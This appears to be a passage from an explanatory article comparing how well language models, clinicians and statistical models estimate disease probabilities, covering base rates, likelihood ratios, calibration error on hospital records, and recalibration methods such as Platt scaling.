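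### Better for individuals, worse for the population

Whether a better prompt fixes such errors depends on what developers measure, as Huang and Lee (2026) found in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked the models to predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines.

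The models' errors differed in direction as well as size. In the survey, 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. A simple statistical model that used the same six characteristics, and was fitted to only about 300 people at a time, matched people's real answers more closely in four of the six comparisons. In the other two, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

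Huang and Lee then varied the prompt. Writing the prompt as a formal survey record instead of a casual description improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety. The same change made the model's overall distribution of answers less accurate. The other two models did not show this trade-off.

Predicting individual cases accurately can conflict with matching a disease's prevalence. If a disease affects 10% of people, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 90% of them but implies a prevalence of 0%. Predicting "yes" for a random 10% gives the right prevalence but is correct for only 82% of people (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Huang and Lee used a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, so answering "no" every time would earn no credit, but a model can still score higher on this measure while matching the distribution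 less well. A developer who improves a chatbot's diagnoses therefore cannot assume that its probabilities have improved too.

### Which findings apply to diseases

The limits on combinations and the conflict between individual and population accuracy follow from arithmetic, so they apply to diseases as much as to opinions. Models' figures for diseases are probably also fair overall but poor for subgroups, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the overall average on benchmark tasks that included diseases.

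The sizes of these errors don't carry over to estimates of disease rates. Many texts give figures for how common the main diseases are, but few give the share of women with traditional values who consider men and women similar at work. Models may therefore estimate disease rates more accurately, at least for large groups.

An error of a given size also matters more when the true figure is small. All six shares in Wu and Xiao's table lie between 30% and 70%, where an error of two points hardly matters. The 45-year-old woman's estimated risk of undiagnosed diabetes is 3.4%, and adding two points would make it 5.4%, or 1.6 times as high.

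## GPT-4 and 553 clinicians estimate the probability of a diagnosis

Someone who distrusts a chatbot's percentage could ask a clinician instead, so the accuracy of clinicians' estimates matters. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues made an early direct comparison in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), giving GPT-4 five questions that 553 American clinicians had already answered.

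The clinicians' answers came from the survey in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021). The 553 clinicians were 290 doctors still in specialist training, 202 fully trained doctors, and 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Four of the five questions described a patient, such as a 45-year-old woman at an annual check-up with no symptoms of breast cancer and no specific risk factors for it. The clinicians estimated the probability that she had the disease, then the probability after a positive mammogram and after a negative one. The fifth question described a hypothetical disease and test.

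The patients were fictional and had no real diagnoses to check the estimates against, so a panel of physicians used published research to set a reference range for each answer.

Rodman and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question 100 times on one day in October 2023, using a prompt that pressed it to give a number. The table shows the median answers. Cardiac ischaemia is a shortage of blood flow to the heart muscle.

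| Question | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before testing | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Breast cancer, before testing | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before testing | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection, before testing | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
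| Urinary tract infection, after a positive culture | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical disease, after a positive test | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians on every question about the probability before testing or after a negative test. On the probability after a positive test, it did better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in the urinary infection case.

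Before testing, GPT-4 also had a smaller average error than the clinicians for the urinary infection (26 percentage points versus 32), although its median estimate of 26% was further from the truth than their 20%. The clinicians' average error was larger because at least a quarter of them answered 50% or more. Averaging individual errors suits a patient's situation because a patient sees one clinician, not the median of 553. GPT-4's estimates varied much less than the clinicians' but were not always accurate. Half of its pneumonia estimates fell between 69% and 78%, far above the reference range.

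### When the question supplies the prevalence

The fifth question was how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, and it included everything needed to calculate the answer. The disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. The test has a sensitivity of 100%, so it detects every case, and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of people without the disease.

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and all of them test positive. Of the other 99,900, 5% also test positive, which is 4,995 people. The answer is therefore

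100 / (100 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

GPT-4 answered correctly almost every time, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. An answer of 95% would be correct only if almost half of the people tested had the disease. Many clinicians may have just repeated the test's specificity.

So GPT-4 could produce the right probability when it had the right inputs. On breast cancer, it had to supply the starting frequency itself, and its estimate was about five times too high. On pneumonia, its estimate was about twice the reference value.

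The contrast is a little less clear than it looks. Researchers have been asking doctors this question since at least 1978, so GPT-4 may have reproduced a memorized answer instead of calculating it. Language models also still have some trouble with this kind of arithmetic. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that current models answered nearly all its questions correctly, but their errors were concentrated in questions requiring Bayesian reasoning and in areas where scientific knowledge is changing.

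The fifth question gave both the prevalence and the test's accuracy, so its result can't show which missing input caused GPT-4's errors on the other four.

### Wrong starting figures and wrong updates

Comparing the answers before and after testing separates the two inputs. Dividing the odds after a positive test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that a clinician or model implicitly used. Morgan and colleagues did this for the clinicians. The GPT-4 column below shows the same calculation for the model's median answers. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives those answers to one decimal place.

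| Positive test | Ratio from research | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 13–33 | 44 | 6 |
| Stress test for cardiac ischaemia | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 |
| Urine culture for urinary tract infection | 9 | 9 | 26 |

For cardiac ischaemia, GPT-4 gave a good estimate of 2.5% before the test. A positive stress test only doubles the odds or slightly more, so the probability should have risen to 5% or 6%, but GPT-4 raised it to 69%. It treated a weak test as strong evidence, so its final estimate was far too high even though it started from a good figure for how common the disease is.

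Most of GPT-4's error on pneumonia came from its starting estimate of 72%. Applying the correct ratio to that estimate would have given 87%, still well above the reference range of 46% to 65%.

GPT-4 appeared to succeed on the mammogram case because two errors cancelled out. Its starting estimate of 1.4% was too high, but it then raised the odds too little and ended at 8%, inside the correct range. Correcting only the second error would have made the answer worse, at between 16% and 32%.

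A missing prevalence therefore doesn't explain every error. But a likelihood ratio is also calculated from population frequencies, so where GPT-4 got the update wrong, it lacked those frequencies or failed to use them.

For the urinary infection, as for diabetes, the answer depended more on the definition of the disease than on any detail about the patient. The patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Bacteria in the urine of someone without symptoms of infection is a separate condition, asymptomatic bacteriuria, so the reference range stays below 9% even after a positive culture. The question was about an infection, and Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted that description. Some of the clinicians recognised the difference.

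### How low a bar the clinicians set

Morgan and colleagues found that the clinicians overestimated the probability of disease in every scenario, before and after testing. Comparing their estimates before testing with a constant answer of "0%" gives a sense of how large their errors were. The errors below are in percentage points from the middle of the reference range.

| Before testing | Clinicians | GPT-4 | Always answering 0% |
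|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 47.3 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Breast cancer | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 11.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Urinary tract infection | 32.2 | 26.2 | 0.5 |

Answering 0% every time would be more accurate than the clinicians in all four cases and GPT-4 in three, though it would be bad medical advice. Doing better than the clinicians is therefore weak evidence that a model has accurate information about how common these diseases are.

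The clinicians were also at a disadvantage because they had no reference materials and had been in practice for a median of three years. Many worked in academic hospitals, whose patients are more often ill than the general public. One said that estimating a probability "isn't how you do medicine." But other evidence suggests that overestimating probabilities is widespread. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a study of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found overestimates in every scenario and the same answer of 95% to a hypothetical question about prevalence and test accuracy. According to a brief from the US health research agency AHRQ, such overestimates probably lead to misdiagnosis after false-positive tests.

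The comparison still matters to a patient whose alternative is a clinician's guess. The median clinician would tell a woman with a positive mammogram that she has a 50% chance of breast cancer. GPT-4 would tell her 8%, which is far closer to the truth, even if only by luck.

The researchers also asked the clinicians about treatment. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat the patient for cardiac ischaemia, although the probability was at most 11%. After a positive urine culture, 71% would prescribe antibiotics to the man without symptoms. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* quotes a critic named Larson, who argues that overestimates might do little harm if clinicians allowed for them when choosing a treatment, and who wrongly says the researchers never asked about this.

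Larson's argument works better for pneumonia, where 72.5% of clinicians would prescribe antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that antibiotics are often appropriate when the chance of infection is only moderate. A clinician can therefore make a reasonable treatment choice even when their estimate of the probability is unreasonable.

The questions also included information that a patient at home would have to gather alone. The pneumonia question reported reduced breath sounds in the lower right lung, which someone would need a stethoscope to detect. In an interview with Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), Rodman similarly said that language models are good at combining information that a physician has selected, but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient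 and finding more information.

### The same questions for o1-preview

GPT-4 answered these questions in 2023, and newer models have done better on some of them. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers asked it each question 100 times and reported the medians in a 2024 preprint. *Science* published the final version of the study in April 2026.

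| Case | Reference before testing | o1-preview | Reference after a positive test | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 70% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 3–9% | 2.8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2–11% | 10.9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 15% | 0–8.3% | 90% |

The clearest improvement was on the stress test. The model's estimate rose from 5% to 10.9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3, within the range found in research. Its starting estimate was slightly worse than GPT-4's, so the improvement came entirely from a better update. For breast cancer, the starting estimate improved from 1.4% to 0.3%.

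The pneumonia estimates hardly changed, and o1-preview still estimated a 90% probability of urinary infection after a positive culture. The *Science* paper describes the model as only "modestly outperforming GPT-4 overall" on these questions. Before testing, its average error was slightly smaller than if it had always answered 0% in three of the four cases, but far larger for the urinary infection (13.8 points against 0.5).

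A study of four fictional patients also can't measure calibration, but studies of hospital records can. OpenAI has since replaced o1-preview, and a current model may well do better.

### Why the diagnoses were better than the probabilities

The same study found much stronger results on diagnosis. o1-preview named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues also tested the full o1 model on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

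| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

A model can list the right disease and still estimate its probability badly, so these results are consistent with the weak ones on probability. All 76 patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so the task was to work out what they had. But for someone typing a question at home, "nothing serious" may be the most likely answer, and judging how likely requires knowing how common the possible diseases are, which a ranked list leaves out.

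The scoring of the lists may also have helped the model. The blogger allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that in the journal cases, a list of any length got full credit if it included the right diagnosis. In 101 of these cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and somewhere in its top ten 81.2% of the time. A question about probability allows only one number, so a longer answer can't improve the score. This objection applies less to the emergency test, which limited everyone to five diagnoses.

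allenlimd also writes that the models and the clinicians all overestimated uncommon diseases on the probability questions. That is fair to GPT-4 and the clinicians but too harsh on o1-preview, whose figure for breast cancer was within the range before testing and slightly below it after a positive mammogram.

Researchers disagree about how well models perform with little information, which is usually all they have when a patient asks. In Boston, o1's lead was largest when patients had just arrived and their records contained the least information. But Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. Average accuracy could also hide differences between patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer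 scientist Wei Xing notes that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong, so nobody knows whether its errors were more common among, say, older people.

### Telling a model where the patient came from

A list of diagnoses depends on base rates when two diseases fit the same findings. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested whether a model's choice of diagnosis changes with the setting. They used 322 cases from "Diagnosis Please", a quiz for radiologists in the journal *Radiology*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, received each patient's history and a written description of the scans, then gave its most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

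The researchers ran every case with three different prompts. One gave no setting. Another said that the case was a quiz question and that rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones were more likely than typical cases. The third told the model that it was a primary care physician seeing a patient at a clinic.

| Prompt | Right diagnosis among the three | Right diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
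| No setting | 64.9% | 57.8% |
| Quiz | 70.2% | 60.2% |
| Primary care | 59.9% | 52.8% |

A change in the assumed base rate would produce this pattern. Suppose a scan's findings are 20 times as common with a rare disease as with a common one. If the common disease is 100 times as frequent among a clinic's patients, the odds of the rare one are 20 to 100, and the common disease is the better answer. Quiz editors prefer rare diseases, so the common one might be only twice as frequent in a quiz. With the same findings, the odds are then 20 to 2 in favour of the rare disease, and it becomes the better answer.

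One case was a woman with pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, linked to a contraceptive coil. When Claude wasn't told where the case came from, it suggested pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer. When told it came from a quiz, Claude put actinomycosis first. Its first list might have been more sensible in a real clinic.

Fukushima and colleagues conclude that language models may follow something like Bayes' rule. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. Quiz answers appear in print, so the word "quiz" could have helped the model recall cases from its training text. The primary care prompt also changed the model's role, so the model may have imitated a generalist who knows fewer rare diseases. The effects were also small. The quiz prompt led to 17 more correct cases out of 322, and its gain in first-choice diagnoses was not statistically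 significant.

The model also did not have to state a probability. It could move rare diseases up its list when the prompt described them as more likely, without estimating how much more likely they were. Yamin and colleagues found that telling models to consider the population probability, without supplying it, made some of the models' estimates worse. The quiz prompt did supply information, but only in words.

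A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms could supply similar information by mentioning that they are at home and have not seen a doctor. That might make the model less likely to suggest rare diseases, but it wouldn't provide a prevalence figure. Fukushima and colleagues propose supplying prevalence figures for a particular region or hospital, but did not test this. GPT-4's answer to the 1-in-1,000 question suggests that a model could use such a figure correctly if it also had the diagnostic test's accuracy.

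Someone would still have to choose the right figure. If the 45-year-old woman who suspects diabetes gave a chatbot the headline prevalence of 15.8%, it could calculate correctly and still overstate her risk.

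## Hospital patients: ranking risks and stating them correctly

Hospital records show who died and who went home, unlike the fictional cases that GPT-4 and the clinicians assessed. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used hospital records to test a model that was well calibrated on medical exam questions. It ranked patients by their risk of dying about as well as a statistical model trained on the hospital's own outcomes. But the average risk it gave was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

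MedJev is an open model related to Jev, the commercial model in Wu and Xiao's survey study. It answers with token probabilities instead of writing text. Lee and colleagues trained it further on clinical notes from the same Boston hospital that supplied the test patients, which may have helped it rank them.

### Why exam questions are easier to calibrate

On the exam benchmark MedQA, MedJev chose the right answer 72.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.039. This ECE measures the gap between the probability the model gives its chosen answers and how often those answers are right.

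The exam also supplies a base rate. Each question has five options and one right answer, so each option is right about a fifth of the time. A patient's record doesn't include how many patients die.

For the hospital test, MedJev received each patient's record as it stood 24 hours after admission and estimated whether the patient would die before discharge. Its AUROC was 92.6%, compared with 90.2% for a classifier trained on up to 1,000 earlier admissions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for MedJev's AUROC is wide, from 88.1% to 96.0%, because few patients died.

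The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, equal to the gap between the average stated risk (31.2%) and the observed rate (2.6%). This means the stated risks were too high in practically every band, because a band with risks that were too low would have raised the ECE but narrowed the gap. A model that favored the most likely answer would have made the opposite error, stating nearly every risk as close to 0%.

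Lee and colleagues tested four other yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome | How often it occurred | AUROC | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 92.6% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 67.1% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 22.9% | 68.8% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival at the emergency department | 37.9% | 74.5% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
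| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 74.2% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

MedJev's probabilities were least accurate for the outcome on which it ranked patients best. Its calibration error fell steadily from the rarest outcome to the most common. Five outcomes are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if the model's probabilities suited a population in which about half of the patients have the outcome.

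A low ECE can also mislead when an outcome is rare, because a model can get one by giving everyone a low risk. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, had an ECE of only 0.02 on hospital deaths, but its AUROC was 71.1%. Predicting a 0% risk for every patient would have given an ECE of 0.026 without ranking the patients at all, so ECE and AUROC are only informative together.

### Gao's 660 patients

Gao and colleagues had described the problem in January 2025, using the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts to identify who had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and blood results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens "yes" and "no", and separately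 asked it for a percentage. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the records themselves.

| | Sepsis | Irregular heartbeat | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| ECE, Llama 3 token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ECE, Llama 3 verbalised probability | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| ECE, classifier trained on the records | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The token probabilities were between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. Answering 33% every time would give an ECE of about 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for an irregular heartbeat and 0.22 for heart failure, close to the values in the table. The errors therefore mostly reflect how far each condition's frequency is from a third. The token probabilities look tolerable for sepsis only because its frequency happens to be closer to a third than those of the other two conditions.

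The verbalised probabilities varied more but were further from the actual rates. If the stated risks were too high in every band, an ECE of 0.77 for heart failure means that they averaged about 88%, when 11% of patients had the condition. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut this ECE to 0.01. Heart failure does not depend on sex enough to justify such a change, so the lower ECE is no more trustworthy than the higher one. The template may also have raised the estimates by describing every patient as "getting worse".

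These two models also could not rank the patients by risk, whereas MedJev could. Their average AUROC was 49.9% for token probabilities and 50.9% for verbalised ones, which is no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the diagnoses from the models' internal representations of each patient. For sepsis, it ranked patients nearly as well as the classifier trained on the original records. The representations therefore contained useful information about the patients that was not reflected in either kind of probability.

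### The same pattern on other datasets

Both models in that study are old. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 31 datasets about subjects such as health, income and taxi journeys, without showing them any examples with known outcomes. The median AUROC was 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the rankings were usually of some use. The two models' median ECEs were 0.24 and 0.17, respectively.

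In many datasets, a model's risk estimates were either too high or too low at every level. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identify which characteristics matter but fail to match their estimates to the overall frequency of the outcome. These are GPT-4o's results on some of the medical datasets.

| Outcome | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital among critically ill patients | 92% | 0.09 |
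| Heart disease | 90% | 0.20 |
| Diabetes, from the BRFSS telephone survey | 82% | 0.09 |
| Diabetes, from diagnostic measurements | 82% | 0.24 |
| Diabetes, from lifestyle statistics | 72% | 0.54 |
| High blood pressure in people over 50 | 75% | 0.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | 66% | 0.13 |

The three diabetes rows all test GPT-4o, but on different groups of people and with different information about them. GPT-4o ranked people equally well in the first two rows, but its calibration error was almost three times as large in the second as in the first, and six times as large in the third. A good result on one diabetes dataset therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o's diabetes figures are right for anyone else.

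Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs that require no outcome data. The most useful was how widely a model's risk estimates varied from person to person. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's estimates had a standard deviation of at least 40 percentage points, its average AUROC was 84%, compared with 72% across all tasks. Gao's token probabilities varied by little more than one point, so they would have looked suspect before anyone checked the patients' charts. But the spread of the estimates doesn't show whether they are too high overall.

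### Survival times for cancer patients

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions of how long patients with five types of cancer would survive with those of statistical models trained on patients from the same hospitals. For lung cancer in one group of hospital patients, GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions were wrong by 2.35 years on average, against 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer in the same group, GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller error, at 5.5 years against 6.6.

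GPT-5.6 Sol ranked patients by survival less accurately than the trained model for every cancer in both groups of patients, even where it came closer on the number of years. The usual measure of ranking is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the shorter predicted survival died first. For prostate cancer, it was 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82% for the trained model.

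Published statistics may explain the difference. Cancer registries and journals report survival by type and stage, so these figures are among the population data a language model is most likely to have read. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the state of the disease, such as its stage and whether it had progressed, the model's average error for lung cancer barely rose, from 2.35 to 2.39 years. This would happen if the model mostly recalled the typical survival for each stage, which would be roughly right for the group, and could add little about the individual patient.

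The model also underestimated survival more at longer time horizons, and its calibration was often poor. Survival figures from earlier patients, who had older treatments, could cause this underestimation, although the study did not test this. An average error of more than two years is large for someone with lung cancer who wants to know how long they have, even if a purpose-built model would do little better.

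### Moving an estimate to another base rate

If a model ranks patients well but its risks fit the wrong population, Bayes' rule offers a repair. Dividing the stated odds by the old base-rate odds leaves the likelihood ratio of everything in the patient's record, and multiplying that by the new base-rate odds gives the corrected odds:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

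Lee and colleagues describe an invented patient, an 81-year-old woman in intensive care with heart failure, severe kidney disease and very low blood pressure. MedJev estimated her risk of dying in hospital at 86%, which is odds of 0.86 / 0.14, or 6.14.

The new base rate is the hospital's death rate of 2.6%, with odds of 0.026 / 0.974, or 0.0267. For the old one, we can try MedJev's average prediction of 31.2%, with odds of 0.312 / 0.688, or 0.453. Her corrected odds are

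6.14 × (0.0267 / 0.453) = 0.36

and her risk is 0.36 / 1.36, or 27%. She is still about ten times as likely to die as the average patient. Someone whom MedJev put at 5% would move to 0.3%. The order of the patients does not change, because the formula multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

The weak point of this correction is the old base rate, which nobody knows for a language model. The average prediction is used as an estimate, but it is probably too low. If a model's figures suited a population in which half of the patients die, its average prediction would still fall well below 50% in a hospital where most records suggest a low risk. With an old base rate of 50%, the woman's corrected risk is 14% instead of 27%, and we can't tell from the formula alone which is closer to her true risk.

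The new base rate also has to describe the right patients. The 2.6% covers adults who were still in hospital a day after admission. In another set of patients from the same hospital's database, all with intensive care records, 13.4% died. The woman is in intensive care, but MedJev's 86% already takes that into account, so only replacing the 2.6% with 13.4% would count it twice. Using the 13.4% correctly would also require the model's average prediction for intensive care patients.

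The formula also assumes that the evidence means the same in both populations. If low blood pressure is a stronger sign of danger in one hospital than in another, changing the base rate will not correct for the difference.

### Recalibrating on local outcomes

Recalibration avoids guessing the old base rate. Researchers take patients whose outcomes they know and find the adjustment that makes the model's risks fit them. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

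log(new odds) = a × log(stated odds) + b

The base-rate formula is the special case in which *a* is 1. Adding *b* to the logarithm multiplies everyone's odds by a fixed number, and in the example above *b* would be −2.83. *a* corrects risks that are too extreme or too cautious. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%.

Recalibration cut MedJev's ECE for hospital deaths from 0.286 to 0.007, slightly better than the 0.014 of the classifier trained on past admissions. The AUROC stayed at 92.6% because Platt scaling does not reorder the patients. For the same reason, recalibration could not improve MedJev's weaker ranking for admissions predicted on arrival at the emergency department, where its AUROC stayed at 74.5%, compared with 80.9% for the trained classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that admissions depend partly on a hospital's policies and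 free beds, which a model cannot infer from a patient's condition.

According to the paper's abstract, this takes 50 to 200 patients, but the detailed results are less encouraging for rare outcomes. With 50 patients, the ECE for hospital deaths was about 0.03, no better than telling everyone "0%". A random sample of 50 would contain one or two deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the five outcomes, so the ECE of 0.007 probably required more than 200. Even so, a few hundred patients is a modest number for a hospital, and no classifier trained on up to 1,000 patients ranked the risk of death as well as MedJev did.

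An adjustment that fits one dataset may not fit another. Lee and colleagues fitted a similar correction on MedQA questions and applied it to three other sets of medical questions. The ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on one set and barely changed on the second. On the third, which consists of difficult case reports, the correction made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.071 to 0.112. They did not test a correction across hospitals, because all their patients came from one. The base-rate formula implies that a correction fitted where 2.6% of patients die would give risks that are too low in a hospital with sicker patients.

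Each outcome also needs its own correction. Lee and colleagues fitted one for deaths, another for readmissions and so on. A company that wanted to recalibrate a public chatbot would need outcome data for every disease users ask about, from people who resemble those users. An individual user cannot do this, because one person's outcome is not enough to fit a correction.

### Training a model to state the right risk

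Developers can also build calibration into the model. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, first examined how reasoning affects a model's probabilities, which matters because many current models reason before they answer. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whether each of 3,228 intensive care patients would die. When it answered directly, its token probabilities for the chosen answer ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, they never fell below 99.98%. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it.

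Asking for a percentage avoids this problem but gives coarse figures. When gpt-oss-120b answered without reasoning, seven values made up 75% of its stated risks, and a single value made up 37%. Patients who receive the same round number can't be ranked against each other.

Jang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to write the case for survival and the case for death separately, then answer without first stating a conclusion. The risk estimate is the token probability of that answer. They trained the model in two stages, both using patients with known outcomes. Across five datasets, four on deaths in intensive care and one on sepsis, the average ECE fell from 0.180 after the first stage to 0.038 after the second.

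The researchers attribute the improvement to the second stage's reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for giving higher risks to patients who had the outcome than to those who did not. But the mix of patients also changed. Each training batch in the first stage contained equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, while batches in the second stage matched the real rates of 4% to 18%. A model trained on equal numbers learns a base rate of 50%, so part of the improvement was probably a base-rate correction. That would help explain why the ECE fell by 79% while the average AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 86.8% to 87.3%.

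The study also tested GPT-5.1, a more recent general model without such training. On a dataset in which 14.2% of patients died, its ECE was 0.085, better than the 0.142 from answering "0%" for everyone. On sepsis, which 4.0% of patients developed, its ECE was 0.161, four times that of answering "0%". Like MedJev, it did worse on the rarer outcome.

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to choosing a reference class. For each patient, it finds the most similar patients in the training data and pulls the model's estimate towards the share of them who had the outcome. It pulls more strongly when that group's outcomes were mixed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and what happened, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. For predictions of death within 30 days, it fell from 0.064 to 0.038, and the AUROC rose slightly, from 88.1%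 to 89.0%. Like the other methods, this one needs outcome data, because the share can be calculated only if someone has recorded what happened to the similar patients.

### Models trained on health records

Another option is to train a model on the records alone, without text. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their small model, Delphi-2M, adapts the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but uses diagnoses as tokens instead of pieces of words. Delphi-2M learned from the medical histories, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British research study.

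These histories avoid the reporting bias of ordinary text because they record each participant's first diagnosis of each disease and their age at the time. Delphi-2M also predicts when the next diagnosis will come, so it can give an absolute rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases. When Shmatko and colleagues grouped participants into five-year age bands, the predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases.

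Delphi-2M's ranking was moderate by comparison, with an average AUROC of about 76% for the next diagnosis and 70% for diagnoses ten years ahead. The researchers also had the model simulate the later lives of more than 63,000 participants from the age of 60. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 agreed well with the real ones. But only 17% of the diagnoses simulated for the first year were correct for the individual, compared with 12% to 13% when the simulation used age and sex alone. A model can therefore reproduce a population's disease rates and still predict poorly which of its members will fall ill. A single HbA1c result predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

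Like a published risk equation, Delphi-2M reflects how often diseases occurred in the people whose data it was trained on. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the general public, and Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned biases from its training data. They tested it without adjustment on the records of 1.93 million Danes, which is a stronger test than using a second sample of volunteers.

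The base-rate formula can correct for volunteers being healthier than the public if the public's disease rate is known. Suppose a disease affects 4% of the volunteers and 6% of the public. The odds of having the disease are then 1.53 times as high in the public, so the formula raises a predicted risk of 10% to 14.5%. This works only if risk factors such as smoking and weight affect the disease equally strongly in both groups.

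## Heart risk with and without the published equation

Researchers have followed large populations and used the results to publish equations for the risk of heart attack and stroke. These equations make heart disease a good test of where language models go wrong. One can compare a model's unaided risk estimate with the equation's, then run the equation on the facts the model extracted from a patient's notes.

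### How SCORE2 turns a population into an equation

The European Society of Cardiology recommends the SCORE2 risk calculator for people aged 40 to 69 who have neither cardiovascular disease nor diabetes. It uses age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings), total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol (the type associated with lower risk) to estimate the probability of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease within ten years.

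*SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (SCORE2 working group, 2021) used records from 677,684 people in 13 countries to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the risk. Over a median of 10.7 years, 30,121 of these people had a cardiovascular event.

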